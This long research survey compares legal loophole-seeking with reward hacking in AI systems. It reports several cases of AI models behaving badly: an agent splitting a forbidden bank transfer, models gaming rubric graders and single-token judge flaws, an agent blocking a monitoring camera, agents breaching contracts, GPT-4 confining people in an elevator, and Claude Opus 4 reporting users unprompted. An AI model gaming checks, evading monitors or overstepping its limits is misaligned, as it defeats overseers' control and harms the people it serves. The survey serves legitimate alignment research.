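A legislator can rarely copy those features, because taxpayers and drug companies act in the same world that the law measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar comparison with financial regulation, where closing one gap tends to move the gaming to something nobody monitors. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that find a regulator's limits by trial and error. Rules designed to resist gaming reduced the harm, but the firms kept some strategies at the edge of those limits.

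### Gemini as regulator and judge

The researchers used Gemini to predict the consequences of each plan, score it, write the new rules and judge whether the plan matched a historical amendment. They checked some of this work by hand. On 100 pairs of plans and amendments, Gemini's verdict matched the human verdict 93 times, while the two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other 83 times. Both human reviewers judged Gemini's list of actions reasonable for 81% of the sample of 64 plans.

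Qwen may therefore have exploited Gemini's mistakes instead of the regulations. To test this, the researchers showed Qwen pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. Qwen was right 53.7% of the time, and its answers depended heavily on which plan came first. The researchers take this as evidence that Qwen wasn't simply gaming the simulator. But training can favour a scorer's errors even if the model can't predict them, just as picking the chatbot's top-scoring answer could favour a filter's errors. For plans that match real amendments, the match is better evidence. About 13% of Qwen's distinct historical plans matched no known amendment, and nobody has shown that those would work.

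The simulation also has no courts, and a real court can reject a plan that satisfies the written rules. Liberty Global lost in court even though its tax plan complied mechanically with the code. Real amendments come after years of lobbying and delay, whereas Gemini's took effect in the next round. Qwen3-30B, released in 2025, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably find more loopholes.

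### Models that look for loopholes on request

Some experiments give a model a goal and an ambiguous instruction without training it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes one in which a model must keep as many gold rings as possible but comply when a user asks for "some". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one item in 318 of 480 trials of this kind. When asked separately, it always recognized that the user wanted more than one.

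The same researchers wrote tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which have two readings. They tested each rule twice, swapping the tax rates the second time, so a model could do well on both tests only by changing its reading to suit its client. The larger models did this to some extent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most, though far from always. Most of these models also judged that the government would prefer the client to pay less, sometimes citing the theory that high rates reduce revenue, so it isn't clear that they saw themselves as defeating the rule. A card game with the same ambiguity avoids this problem, because the models identified that their opponent wanted them to get fewer points. They still tended to choose the reading that gave them more.

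Real tax law is harder for models. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, turned 36 known American tax schemes into a test. They gave models the legal texts, the client's situation and the goal, and a tax expert graded the models' schemes. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. Even these successes don't seem to be simple recall, because the public descriptions leave out the details, and newer models could fill in a single missing step only about half the time.

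One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. An investor and some partners hold a fund that makes two opposite bets, so one gains exactly what the other loses. The fund closes the losing bet while the investor owns most of it. The partners then put in more money, which reduces the investor's share, and the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year. If one bet loses $10 million, the other gains $10 million, and the investor's share falls from 90% to 10% in between, the investor reports a loss of $9 million and a gain of $1 million, although the fund as a whole made nothing. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) quotes the scheme's discoverers, who say it would probably lose in court but still call it a wake-up call.

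Badhe (2025), in *LegalSim*, trained agents to fight simulated lawsuits. The trained agents beat a directly prompted language model and used sequences of permitted steps that mainly raised the other side's costs. Their objective partly rewarded this, so *LegalSim* is weaker evidence than SocioHack that exploitation appears without anyone asking for it.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents often broke contracts outright instead of using loopholes. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed about 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate. One supplier, running on Claude Opus 5, stopped performing once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. Closing gaps in the contract's wording wouldn't have prevented that breach.

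### Testing a law before it passes

The same searches could help the people who write rules. The SocioHack researchers suggest that regulators train a model against a draft and fix the loopholes it finds, with human experts checking each result. If this worked as well as it did in the historical tests, it would find about six in ten loopholes. That would be valuable, since Congress took 19 years to close the loophole that allowed repeated delays under the drug patent law. But companies could run the same search, and a company needs only one loophole that the regulators missed.

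The idea is older than SocioHack. Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023) describes plans at Johns Hopkins University for a system that would read proposed tax laws and warn drafters about unintended consequences. The 36 tax schemes came out of that project. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors have given all 36 to researchers at the Internal Revenue Service but published only five, partly to avoid helping people design new ones.

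Another approach is to translate the law into computer code and search it directly. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, did this for a company that sells the same technology in four countries and can also set up a subsidiary in Bermuda. The program tries different arrangements of subsidiaries and licences and calculates the after-tax profit for each. The company sells the same things to the same customers under every arrangement, so its tax should be roughly the same. A group of arrangements with much higher profits therefore suggests a loophole, and no model has to judge what the legislature intended.

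The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions that are part of the Dutch sandwich, a well-known scheme. The researchers had picked laws relevant to that scheme, so finding it shows that the method works but not that it would discover a new one. Someone also has to translate each law into code, which is slow and requires choosing one reading of any ambiguous passage.

Language models can read a draft without this translation, but in 2025 they were poor at finding its flaws. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, asked lawyers to plant serious flaws in real legislation, for example by slightly narrowing a definition so that conduct the law was meant to ban became legal. Six models received both versions and had to review the changes for Australia's legislative drafters. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage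 points.

This is far from SocioHack's 61%, but the tasks differ. Each altered law had one correct answer, and finding it often required following a definition to distant sections, while Qwen had 60 attempts at regulations with several known gaps. Newer models would probably do better on both. The planted flaws are the more relevant test for a drafter, because a new bill's loopholes aren't yet in any model's training data.

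Drafters would also need a way to discard bad suggestions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of their 36 schemes so that the scheme could no longer work. Claude Sonnet 4 still labeled 20 of the broken schemes legally viable, and OpenAI's o3 labeled 12 viable. A drafting office that relied on such a model would spend much of its experts' time on loopholes that don't exist.

Speed may matter more than accuracy if many people start searching for loopholes at once. In Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, Jack Clark responds to SocioHack by predicting an "institutional DDoS", named after the attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic. Automated systems would exploit so many policy processes that institutions couldn't keep up. Testing draft laws in advance would reduce that load, but existing laws would need testing too.

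## Fixed prohibitions and judgment in the written principles for AI models

In SocioHack, nothing in the training score represented what the regulator wanted. Companies that sell AI models try to supply this by writing down how a model should behave and training it on the text. Like legislators, they can forbid an action outright, or they can explain what matters and leave the model to decide each case.

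### Three sets of principles

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two broad approaches to guiding a model, having it follow clear rules and cultivating good judgment. Anthropic mostly chose judgment for its model, Claude, which it compares with "experienced senior professionals" whom people trust to work without a rigid checklist. But it also sets a few hard constraints that Claude should never break, including a ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic writes that bright lines can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and it uses them for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

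Anthropic's previous constitution was basically a list of separate principles, according to The Decoder. The company replaced it after concluding that a model needs to understand why a behaviour matters. Anthropic uses the new constitution to generate training data, so the wording helps shape the model.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command", as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026). In the 2025 version, neither users nor the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override the top-level rules, but either can change the defaults below them. OpenAI keeps the top level small so that people can adapt the model to their needs. The Model Spec therefore sets out who may change a rule as well as how much the rule leaves to judgment.

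Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models in September 2026, which should guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The draft bans certain actions and promotes a "humanist" mindset (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). Microsoft expects AI to surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and calls controlling such systems "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (MediaPost, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026).

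THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task. If a model can't complete a task within the rules, it must fail the task rather than work around them. This resembles an anti-abuse rule in tax law, except that the model has to apply it to its own conduct. No list can cover every workaround, so even this strict command depends on the model's judgment.

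### The case for fixed prohibitions

Anthropic uses hard constraints for much the same reasons that a lawyer might prefer rules. People can know in advance what the model will refuse, and violations are easier to identify. A tester can send a model 10,000 requests for help with a bioweapon and count how often it helps. It is much harder to test whether the model sensibly weighed a user's privacy against somebody else's safety, because testers may disagree about the right answer.

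Prohibitions should also make a model harder to manipulate. A user who wants forbidden help can try one argument after another, and as in the searches described earlier, even a small chance of success each time adds up. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to keep to a hard constraint even when Claude finds an argument against it plausible. The user can still try to disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one.

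An IT Pro columnist, writing in *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, thinks Anthropic undermines this protection by explaining its constraints. Anthropic does so because it wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree" with them, which the columnist sees as an invitation to debate. The objection has some force, but a model can discuss the reasons for a rule without treating the rule as negotiable, as people often do with laws.

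A prohibition also helps the people who supervise the model. Suppose a model lies to its developers and says the lie was necessary to prevent a disaster. If the model's principles let it weigh honesty against other goods, some staff may accept the explanation, and the company may never agree that something went wrong. If the principles forbid such lies, everyone can see that the model broke a rule, however good its explanation is.

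A model that is free to do nothing can obey any number of prohibitions at once, but duties to bring something about can conflict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a person "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm." The researchers told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to operate an elevator under these laws during a deadly epidemic. When a couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It released them later, reasoning that holding them any longer risked doing more harm than good. A ban on harming people, without the clause about inaction, would have given it much less reason to lock them in.

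### The case for judgment

Anthropic's main objection to bright lines is that they can be applied poorly "in unanticipated situations or when followed too rigidly". *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) recounts how the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the problem with a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, a military truck that will serve as a memorial, or an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim. The town could add definitions and exceptions, but those would need interpreting too. Hart's answer was to apply the words directly in their settled core of meaning and use discretion at the disputed edge.

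Anthropic similarly intends its hard constraints to decide only flagrant cases, such as a request that Claude knows is for a weapon of mass destruction, and leaves unclear cases to judgment. A chemistry question that might be dangerous therefore comes under the general principles.

A second argument comes from Anthropic's worry that narrow rules can teach a model unintended lessons. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. Explaining the rule's purpose should make that lesson less likely, since Claude could then see when the recommendation is useful.

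Judgment should also leave fewer loopholes. In the story about heroin, the AI moved to cocaine because the programmers had only told it what to avoid. A model that had learned why they objected would have rejected both drugs and the advertising campaign. This is the best argument for using judgment to prevent exploitation, but it assumes that the model learns the intended purpose and gives it more weight than the task, since a model that only knows the purpose may still use the loophole.

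Broad principles can also lead a model to do things nobody asked for. He and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it judged their conduct "egregiously immoral", although Anthropic hadn't explicitly told it to do so. The researchers suggest that a vague instruction to reduce risks for humanity could encourage such behaviour, but acknowledge that the causal link is hard to establish.

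In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany raises a different concern, that the constitution describes only briefly and abstractly the more specific guidelines Anthropic can give Claude. When American accountants gave up percentage tests for leases, the percentages came back as guidance. If the same happens with Claude, much of what it is allowed to do will depend on detailed rules that outsiders can't read.

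### Five models, one rule, different verdicts

Developers who leave matters to judgment need to know whether models apply the same words in the same way, both during training and afterwards. In Anthropic's original method, one copy of a model criticized draft answers against a randomly chosen principle, and a model later judged which of two answers followed a principle better. Any confusion about what a principle means is therefore trained into the next model.

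He et al. adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into statements such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google then judged whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each statement. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for a principle about equality and fair treatment and for another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

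The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because a single dissenter counts as disagreement. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, they would fail to agree in half of all conversations. The second figure is bad even when compared with chance, since five judges who flipped coins would disagree 94% of the time.

Part of the trouble is probably that many principles are irrelevant to most conversations. A pancake recipe doesn't express a desire for humanity's benefit, but it doesn't conflict with one either, so a judge that has to give a verdict could reasonably decide either way. A court would normally settle whether a rule applies to a case before applying it, but He and colleagues note that Anthropic's method never checks this for its principles.

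### Remedies from statutory interpretation

Judges have conventions for reading unclear laws, and He and colleagues turned twelve of them into instructions for the five models. One instruction was to read a rule narrowly, like a textualist judge who stays close to the words. Another was to read it broadly, which the researchers liken to purposivism, the approach of interpreting a law by its purpose. The rest came from more specific conventions, such as not adding to a law what its text leaves out.

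The researchers tested these instructions on the five principles that had caused the most disagreement. On all five, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on the principle against making assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it on the one about humanity's benefit.

The second remedy was to rewrite the principle, as an agency does when it issues regulations under a vague statute. Here a single model judged each case twelve times, once under each convention, and the researchers measured the disagreement as entropy. If a share *p* of the readings find that an answer complies, the entropy is

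−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The entropy is 0 when all twelve readings agree, 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept the ones that lowered the entropy without changing the meaning too much. The table gives averages over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

| Original principle | Entropy | Revised principle | Entropy |
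|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
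| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. This explains much of their success, because the pancake recipe doesn't oppose slavery but clearly doesn't condone it either. It also changes what the principle requires, since a neutral summary of a slaveholder's speech might satisfy the new wording but not the old. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning in the revisions the researchers selected, but the difference would affect an optimizer that searches for the least demanding way to comply.

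Entropy also measures agreement rather than correctness. Twelve readings that all reject the pancake recipe get the same perfect score as twelve that accept it. The last two revisions still impose duties, and it's unclear how a recipe could prioritize reducing global risks. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still differ from what the rule's author intended. Anthropic has since replaced the constitution they tested with a longer text that gives reasons, which might produce more agreement or just add more material to disagree about.

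### The letter or the purpose

He and colleagues also examined how models read a rule when given no instructions on interpreting it. They took the conversations in which the narrow and broad instructions led to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave without instructions. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. The exceptions included a principle about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, which most of the models read narrowly.

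A broad reading isn't always faithful to a rule's purpose. If a park bans vehicles, a broad reading of "vehicle" would keep an ambulance out, even though the ban's purpose is a reason to let it in. So the result shows that models tend to extend rules, which may lead to unnecessary refusals as well as fewer loopholes.

The models in this test had nothing to gain from either verdict. In the gold-ring experiment, Llama-3.1-70B had a goal of its own and usually gave away as little as the wording allowed. A close relative, Llama 3.3 70B, was among the five judges that tended toward the broad reading. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results fit the pattern among tax advisers and accountants, whose reading of a vague rule depends partly on what they stand to gain. A test in which a model only judges other people's conduct may therefore be weak evidence of how it reads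 a rule that blocks its own goal.

### Splitting a forbidden transfer

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Mistral 7B on tasks that conflicted with a rule. They simulated a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and explicitly banned splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Each model received 50 prompts of each of five types in three settings. In the first, it was a chatbot that could only answer in words. In the other two, it was an agent that could make transfers, and the bank blocked forbidden transfers in one and let them through in the other.

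One prompt was a request to transfer $2,000, described as an internal correction. The chatbot refused because the amount was over the limit. The agent said it would use "two separate transactions to complete the correction" and sent $1,000 twice. Nobody had suggested splitting the transfer or asked the agent to evade the rules.

The table gives the share of agent runs that contained any violation, whether the bank blocked it or not.

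| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

These figures combine split payments with attempts to send the whole amount at once, which is simple disobedience. Yu and colleagues report splitting in only "several instances" and give no separate rate. As chatbots, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy, but Mistral did in up to 18% of cases, often because it misread the rule. In emergencies, Mistral's rate was 18% whether or not it could act.

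Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking hides a model's bad intentions. On the arithmetic prompts, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. But the 41% figure comes from the version in which the bank blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain the gap.

The study tested only two old models on one kind of task, so it can't establish how common splitting is, especially among the far more capable agents of late 2026. It does show that an agent can find the nearest unblocked strategy without being trained to, though splitting wasn't strictly unblocked here, because the bank had banned it too. The agent followed the policy's numerical rule but broke the ban on splitting, which depended on the purpose of the transfers. Under Microsoft's draft, it should have reported that it couldn't make the transfer.

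### Split cash deposits in American law

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. They must also add together a customer's same-day transactions if they know about them. A customer with $18,000 could still avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Congress made this a crime in 1986, but only for people who split the money to avoid the report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening because those are the day's takings commits no offence.

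The purpose test therefore protects the $10,000 threshold against people trying to get around it, while keeping it precise for everyone else. A lower threshold wouldn't provide that protection, because customers could make smaller deposits.

However, purpose is hard to define. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court heard the case of a gambler who paid part of a casino debt with cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. He admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports. The court held, five to four, that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting the payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year. The broader offence then caught people with lawful earnings, and the Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses because of their deposit patterns. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money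 from an illegal source or money split to conceal another crime.

Unlike a prosecutor, who can't repeat a customer's week without the reporting rule, an AI developer can run the same agent with and without a limit. If the agent sends $2,000 in one transfer without the limit and in two with it, the limit caused the split. This test doesn't require a theory of the agent's intent or trust in its explanation. But to prevent harm, the test would have to run before the payment, and an agent that sent two payments for two real invoices would have to pass.

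### Aligning AI with the law

Kolt and colleagues propose drawing much more on law when designing AI systems, an approach they call legal alignment. It has three parts. Developers could train a system to obey the laws that would apply to a person in its position, so that a system writing advertisements wouldn't commit fraud. They could adapt legal methods of interpretation, as He and colleagues did. They could also borrow legal structures, such as the rules about when an employee must ask an employer for clarification before acting.

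Kolt and colleagues argue mainly from legitimacy. A company writes its model's principles largely in private, while a democratic legislature makes law in public and has to answer for it. Law also has a long record of decided cases, whereas the Model Spec gives only a few short examples for a principle like "uphold fairness". They present legal compliance as a "lower bound" that other safety methods would add to.

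They also list open questions about their proposal. One is which country's law a system should follow when its developer, servers, user and the people it affects are in different places, and who should decide. Another is how to test compliance. Most existing tests measure how much law a model knows, not whether it obeys the law while doing other tasks, and developers have an incentive to game any test that becomes a benchmark. Laws also change, and they tend to lag behind new technology.

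Two of the questions that Kolt and colleagues leave open bear on loopholes. The first is whether legal concepts such as intent, which were made for human minds, suit AI systems. This matters because the offence of splitting deposits and much of the law against tax shelters depend on purpose. The second is whether a system should read laws by their words or by their aims. A system that followed only the words of the tax code could have designed Project Soy. One that also followed the court decisions on economic substance would have had to predict how two out of three judges would vote eight years later.

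Caputo suggests using cases to give principles a more definite meaning, as courts do. When people choose a principle for a model, another model would generate examples of how the principle might apply, and the people would mark the ones that match what they meant. Those decisions would guide later ones. People who disagree about why an answer is wrong could still agree that it is wrong.

Caputo hasn't tested the method and is unsure whether models would generate the right examples. They tend to produce typical cases, such as a car in the park, but the useful ones are at the edge of a word's meaning. Somebody would also have to decide how much weight each precedent carries and what happens when two principles conflict. If the approved answers were published, people trying to get a model to do something its developers would have refused could use them as a safe harbour, as taxpayers use favourable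 tax decisions.

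## Language-model graders that apply broad standards

Developers who prefer judgment to fixed rules can also build judgment into training. A second language model, the grader, scores how well each answer meets some standard, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Broad standards are hard to plan around in tax law, but a standard that a grader has learned may be easier to game, because the model being trained can try many answers and learn from their scores.

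### From a standard to a score

The standard can be a single sentence. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a model can learn ethical behaviour from one written principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The largest models generalized from it and became harmless assistants with no stated interest in power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a model fills in the meaning of such a phrase from its training data, and that people can't easily discover that meaning before they deploy the model.

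The other common form is a rubric, a checklist written for one question. The grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

*R* = Σ *wₖsₖ* / Σ *wₖ*,

where *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *sₖ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets three of four equally weighted criteria scores 0.75.

Most of the experiments below use the training algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to each question, often eight or sixteen. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers with positive results more likely. GRPO uses only the rewards, so it works the same way whether the grader's instructions are vague or precise.

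### Quality that rises and then falls

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when training keeps raising the score from a learned reward model. They measured quality with a separate "gold" reward model that played no part in the training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the gold score rose and then fell.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored Qwen's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from gpt-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Sonnet makes mistakes too,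 but a constant bias in its grading couldn't make its scores fall while gpt-4o-mini's rose.

The grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two explanations. To measure grader error, it looks at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and reports the share of those credits that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With gpt-4o-mini as the grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was to pass an answer that supplied only one of two things a criterion asked for.

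The second explanation holds even with the better grader. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training made the answers 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

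Judges who compared overall quality noticed what the checklist had missed. This is weaker evidence for broad standards than it looks, because nobody had trained the model to please those judges.

### One overall score or many separate points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a fair test because it keeps the criteria word for word and changes how the grader combines them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

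| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria in groups that count only if all are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

When a grader scores each criterion separately, easy points can make up for a missed decision. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening answers by 42% barely helped.

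Using an overall score recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, so general judgment seems harder to game than a sum of small points. The model's answers were still much less appropriate than before training. The untrained model did better partly because it gave cautious answers that missed most of the detailed requirements, so not all of the drop is a loss. The overall score helped much less on science questions, and in writing tasks even scoring each requirement separately improved appropriateness.

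Broad verdicts can also leave a model with less to learn from. In another version, the grader gave a single yes or no for the whole checklist. In about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer then got the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups.

### Errors unrelated to the wording

Graders can make errors even when the standard is narrow and the instruction is very clear. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested graders that only had to compare an answer with a reference solution. Many strong models accepted an answer that consisted only of a stock opening such as "Solution", and larger graders were often more vulnerable.

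Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of these flaws a model would exploit first. Training can reinforce a meaningless answer only if the model writes it and the grader accepts it. So they multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = answers per step × chance of writing it × chance of acceptance.

With 256 answers per step, a string that the model writes 1% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3 rewards per step. A string that the model writes 3% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time earns about 4.6, so the model should exploit the second string first, even though the grader rejects it more often.

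The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems in 36 main runs, using seven graders. Exploitation began in 12 runs. The first string exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because GRPO gives a rewarded answer a higher adjusted score when fewer of the other answers are rewarded. The score is 2.47 if one of eight answers earns a reward, compared with 0.54 each if six do.

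Before these runs, the researchers taught the model to write such strings occasionally, because the original model almost never did (19 times in about 175,000 answers). Without that training, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about which loophole a model finds first than about how often models find loopholes on their own.

### Nay's argument about learned standards

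John Nay, who founded the company Norm Ai, is more optimistic about vague standards. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, Nay points out that nobody can tell an AI agent in advance what to do in every situation, just as no contract covers every contingency. Courts fill the gaps in contracts with standards such as "reasonable", and a model that has studied how courts applied these standards could use them in the same way. Nay argues that an AI does not need a court to settle what a standard means, because standards are "learned from past legal application and implemented up front".

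Nay's main example is a fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone like a financial adviser to put the client's interests first. An agent told to maximize a client's wealth at retirement might take huge risks. If its owner changes the goal to a high probability of a comfortable sum, the agent might buy assets that are worth a lot on paper but the client can't turn into cash. A duty to the client covers both failures, and others that nobody has thought of. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) claims more generally that standards help people extend shared expectations to new situations.

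Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, tested whether models understood fiduciary duty, with questions based on court opinions. A model from 2020 got 27% right, worse than guessing, while OpenAI's latest model in January 2023 got 78%. Models have improved a lot since then, and the best ones probably understand it quite well.

### A frozen grader is a fixed function

A grader that understands a standard can still be gamed. Developers usually freeze the grader during training, so the same answer and instructions get the same score each time, apart from any randomness in how the grader writes its verdict. However vague the instructions are, the answers it will accept are fixed in advance. This makes the grader, like a trained safety filter, a rule in Kaplow's sense, and an optimizer can search it for gaps as it would any other rule. Nobody, including the developer, can find those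 gaps first by reading through the grader.

A human judge's opinions are also more or less fixed on any given day. The important difference is that a planner can get far more rulings from a language-model grader. Liberty Global drafted sixteen versions of its tax plan and, years later, got a court's verdict on one. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs collected 76,800 verdicts in 300 steps.

Nay concedes in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* that every reward is a proxy for what people want, and that more capable AI can make the mismatch worse. The paper's argument is strongest for an agent that applies a fiduciary duty to its own choices. But Nay also proposes training models with legal feedback, which makes the learned standard a grader, with all of a grader's weaknesses.

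A model can search a grader for errors, as the objection shows, but it may not find any it can exploit. One of Lyu and colleagues' graders accepted each of the fourteen test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model trained against it exploited it. But that grader had reference answers to mathematics problems, and nothing comparable exists for "reasonable care".

Developers can also weaken the search. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on school mathematics with a small model as the grader. The grader's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early. Steering training away from regions where small changes to the model have large effects prevented the worst of this, and let a weaker grader do as well as a stronger one used without this method. Penalizing the model for drifting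 from its original behaviour also helped in this experiment, but in the medical experiment that penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

Another method shortens the period over which an agent can plan. In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the agent learns to win an overseer's approval over the next step or few steps, and the overseer considers the long-term effects. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a game on a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent can score twice by blocking the camera that monitors it. In published data from the original MONA experiments, an ordinarily trained agent cheated in this way 91.5% of the time. When approval was calculated exactly from the true values of each move, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

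Heath replaced exact approval with two simple learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best agent trained on the difference between their predictions never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's configurations had a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether learned approval resists gaming.

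### Verdicts that come after training

Much of the protection a legal standard offers comes from how courts apply it rather than from its wording. A court decides after the conduct has occurred, can impose penalties, asks about purpose and can change its approach. Training would need a counterpart to each of these features.

A grader whose scores never enter the reward is the counterpart of a legal decision that comes after a taxpayer has acted. The stronger graders in Yang's and Mahmoud's experiments had this role, and they detected the decline in quality because training had never rewarded the model for scoring well with them. But a later decision deters a taxpayer who thinks about it beforehand, whereas GRPO changes a model only in response to scores it has already received. The stronger graders' scores therefore could not deter the small models in these experiments, though a more capable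 agent might anticipate a later review.

The developers therefore have to act on the verdict, by stopping early or going back to an earlier version of the model. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal for when to stop that takes little compute. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without it. That gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger graders' scores peaked. With the weak grader, training longer brought no further improvement, although that grader's own score kept rising.

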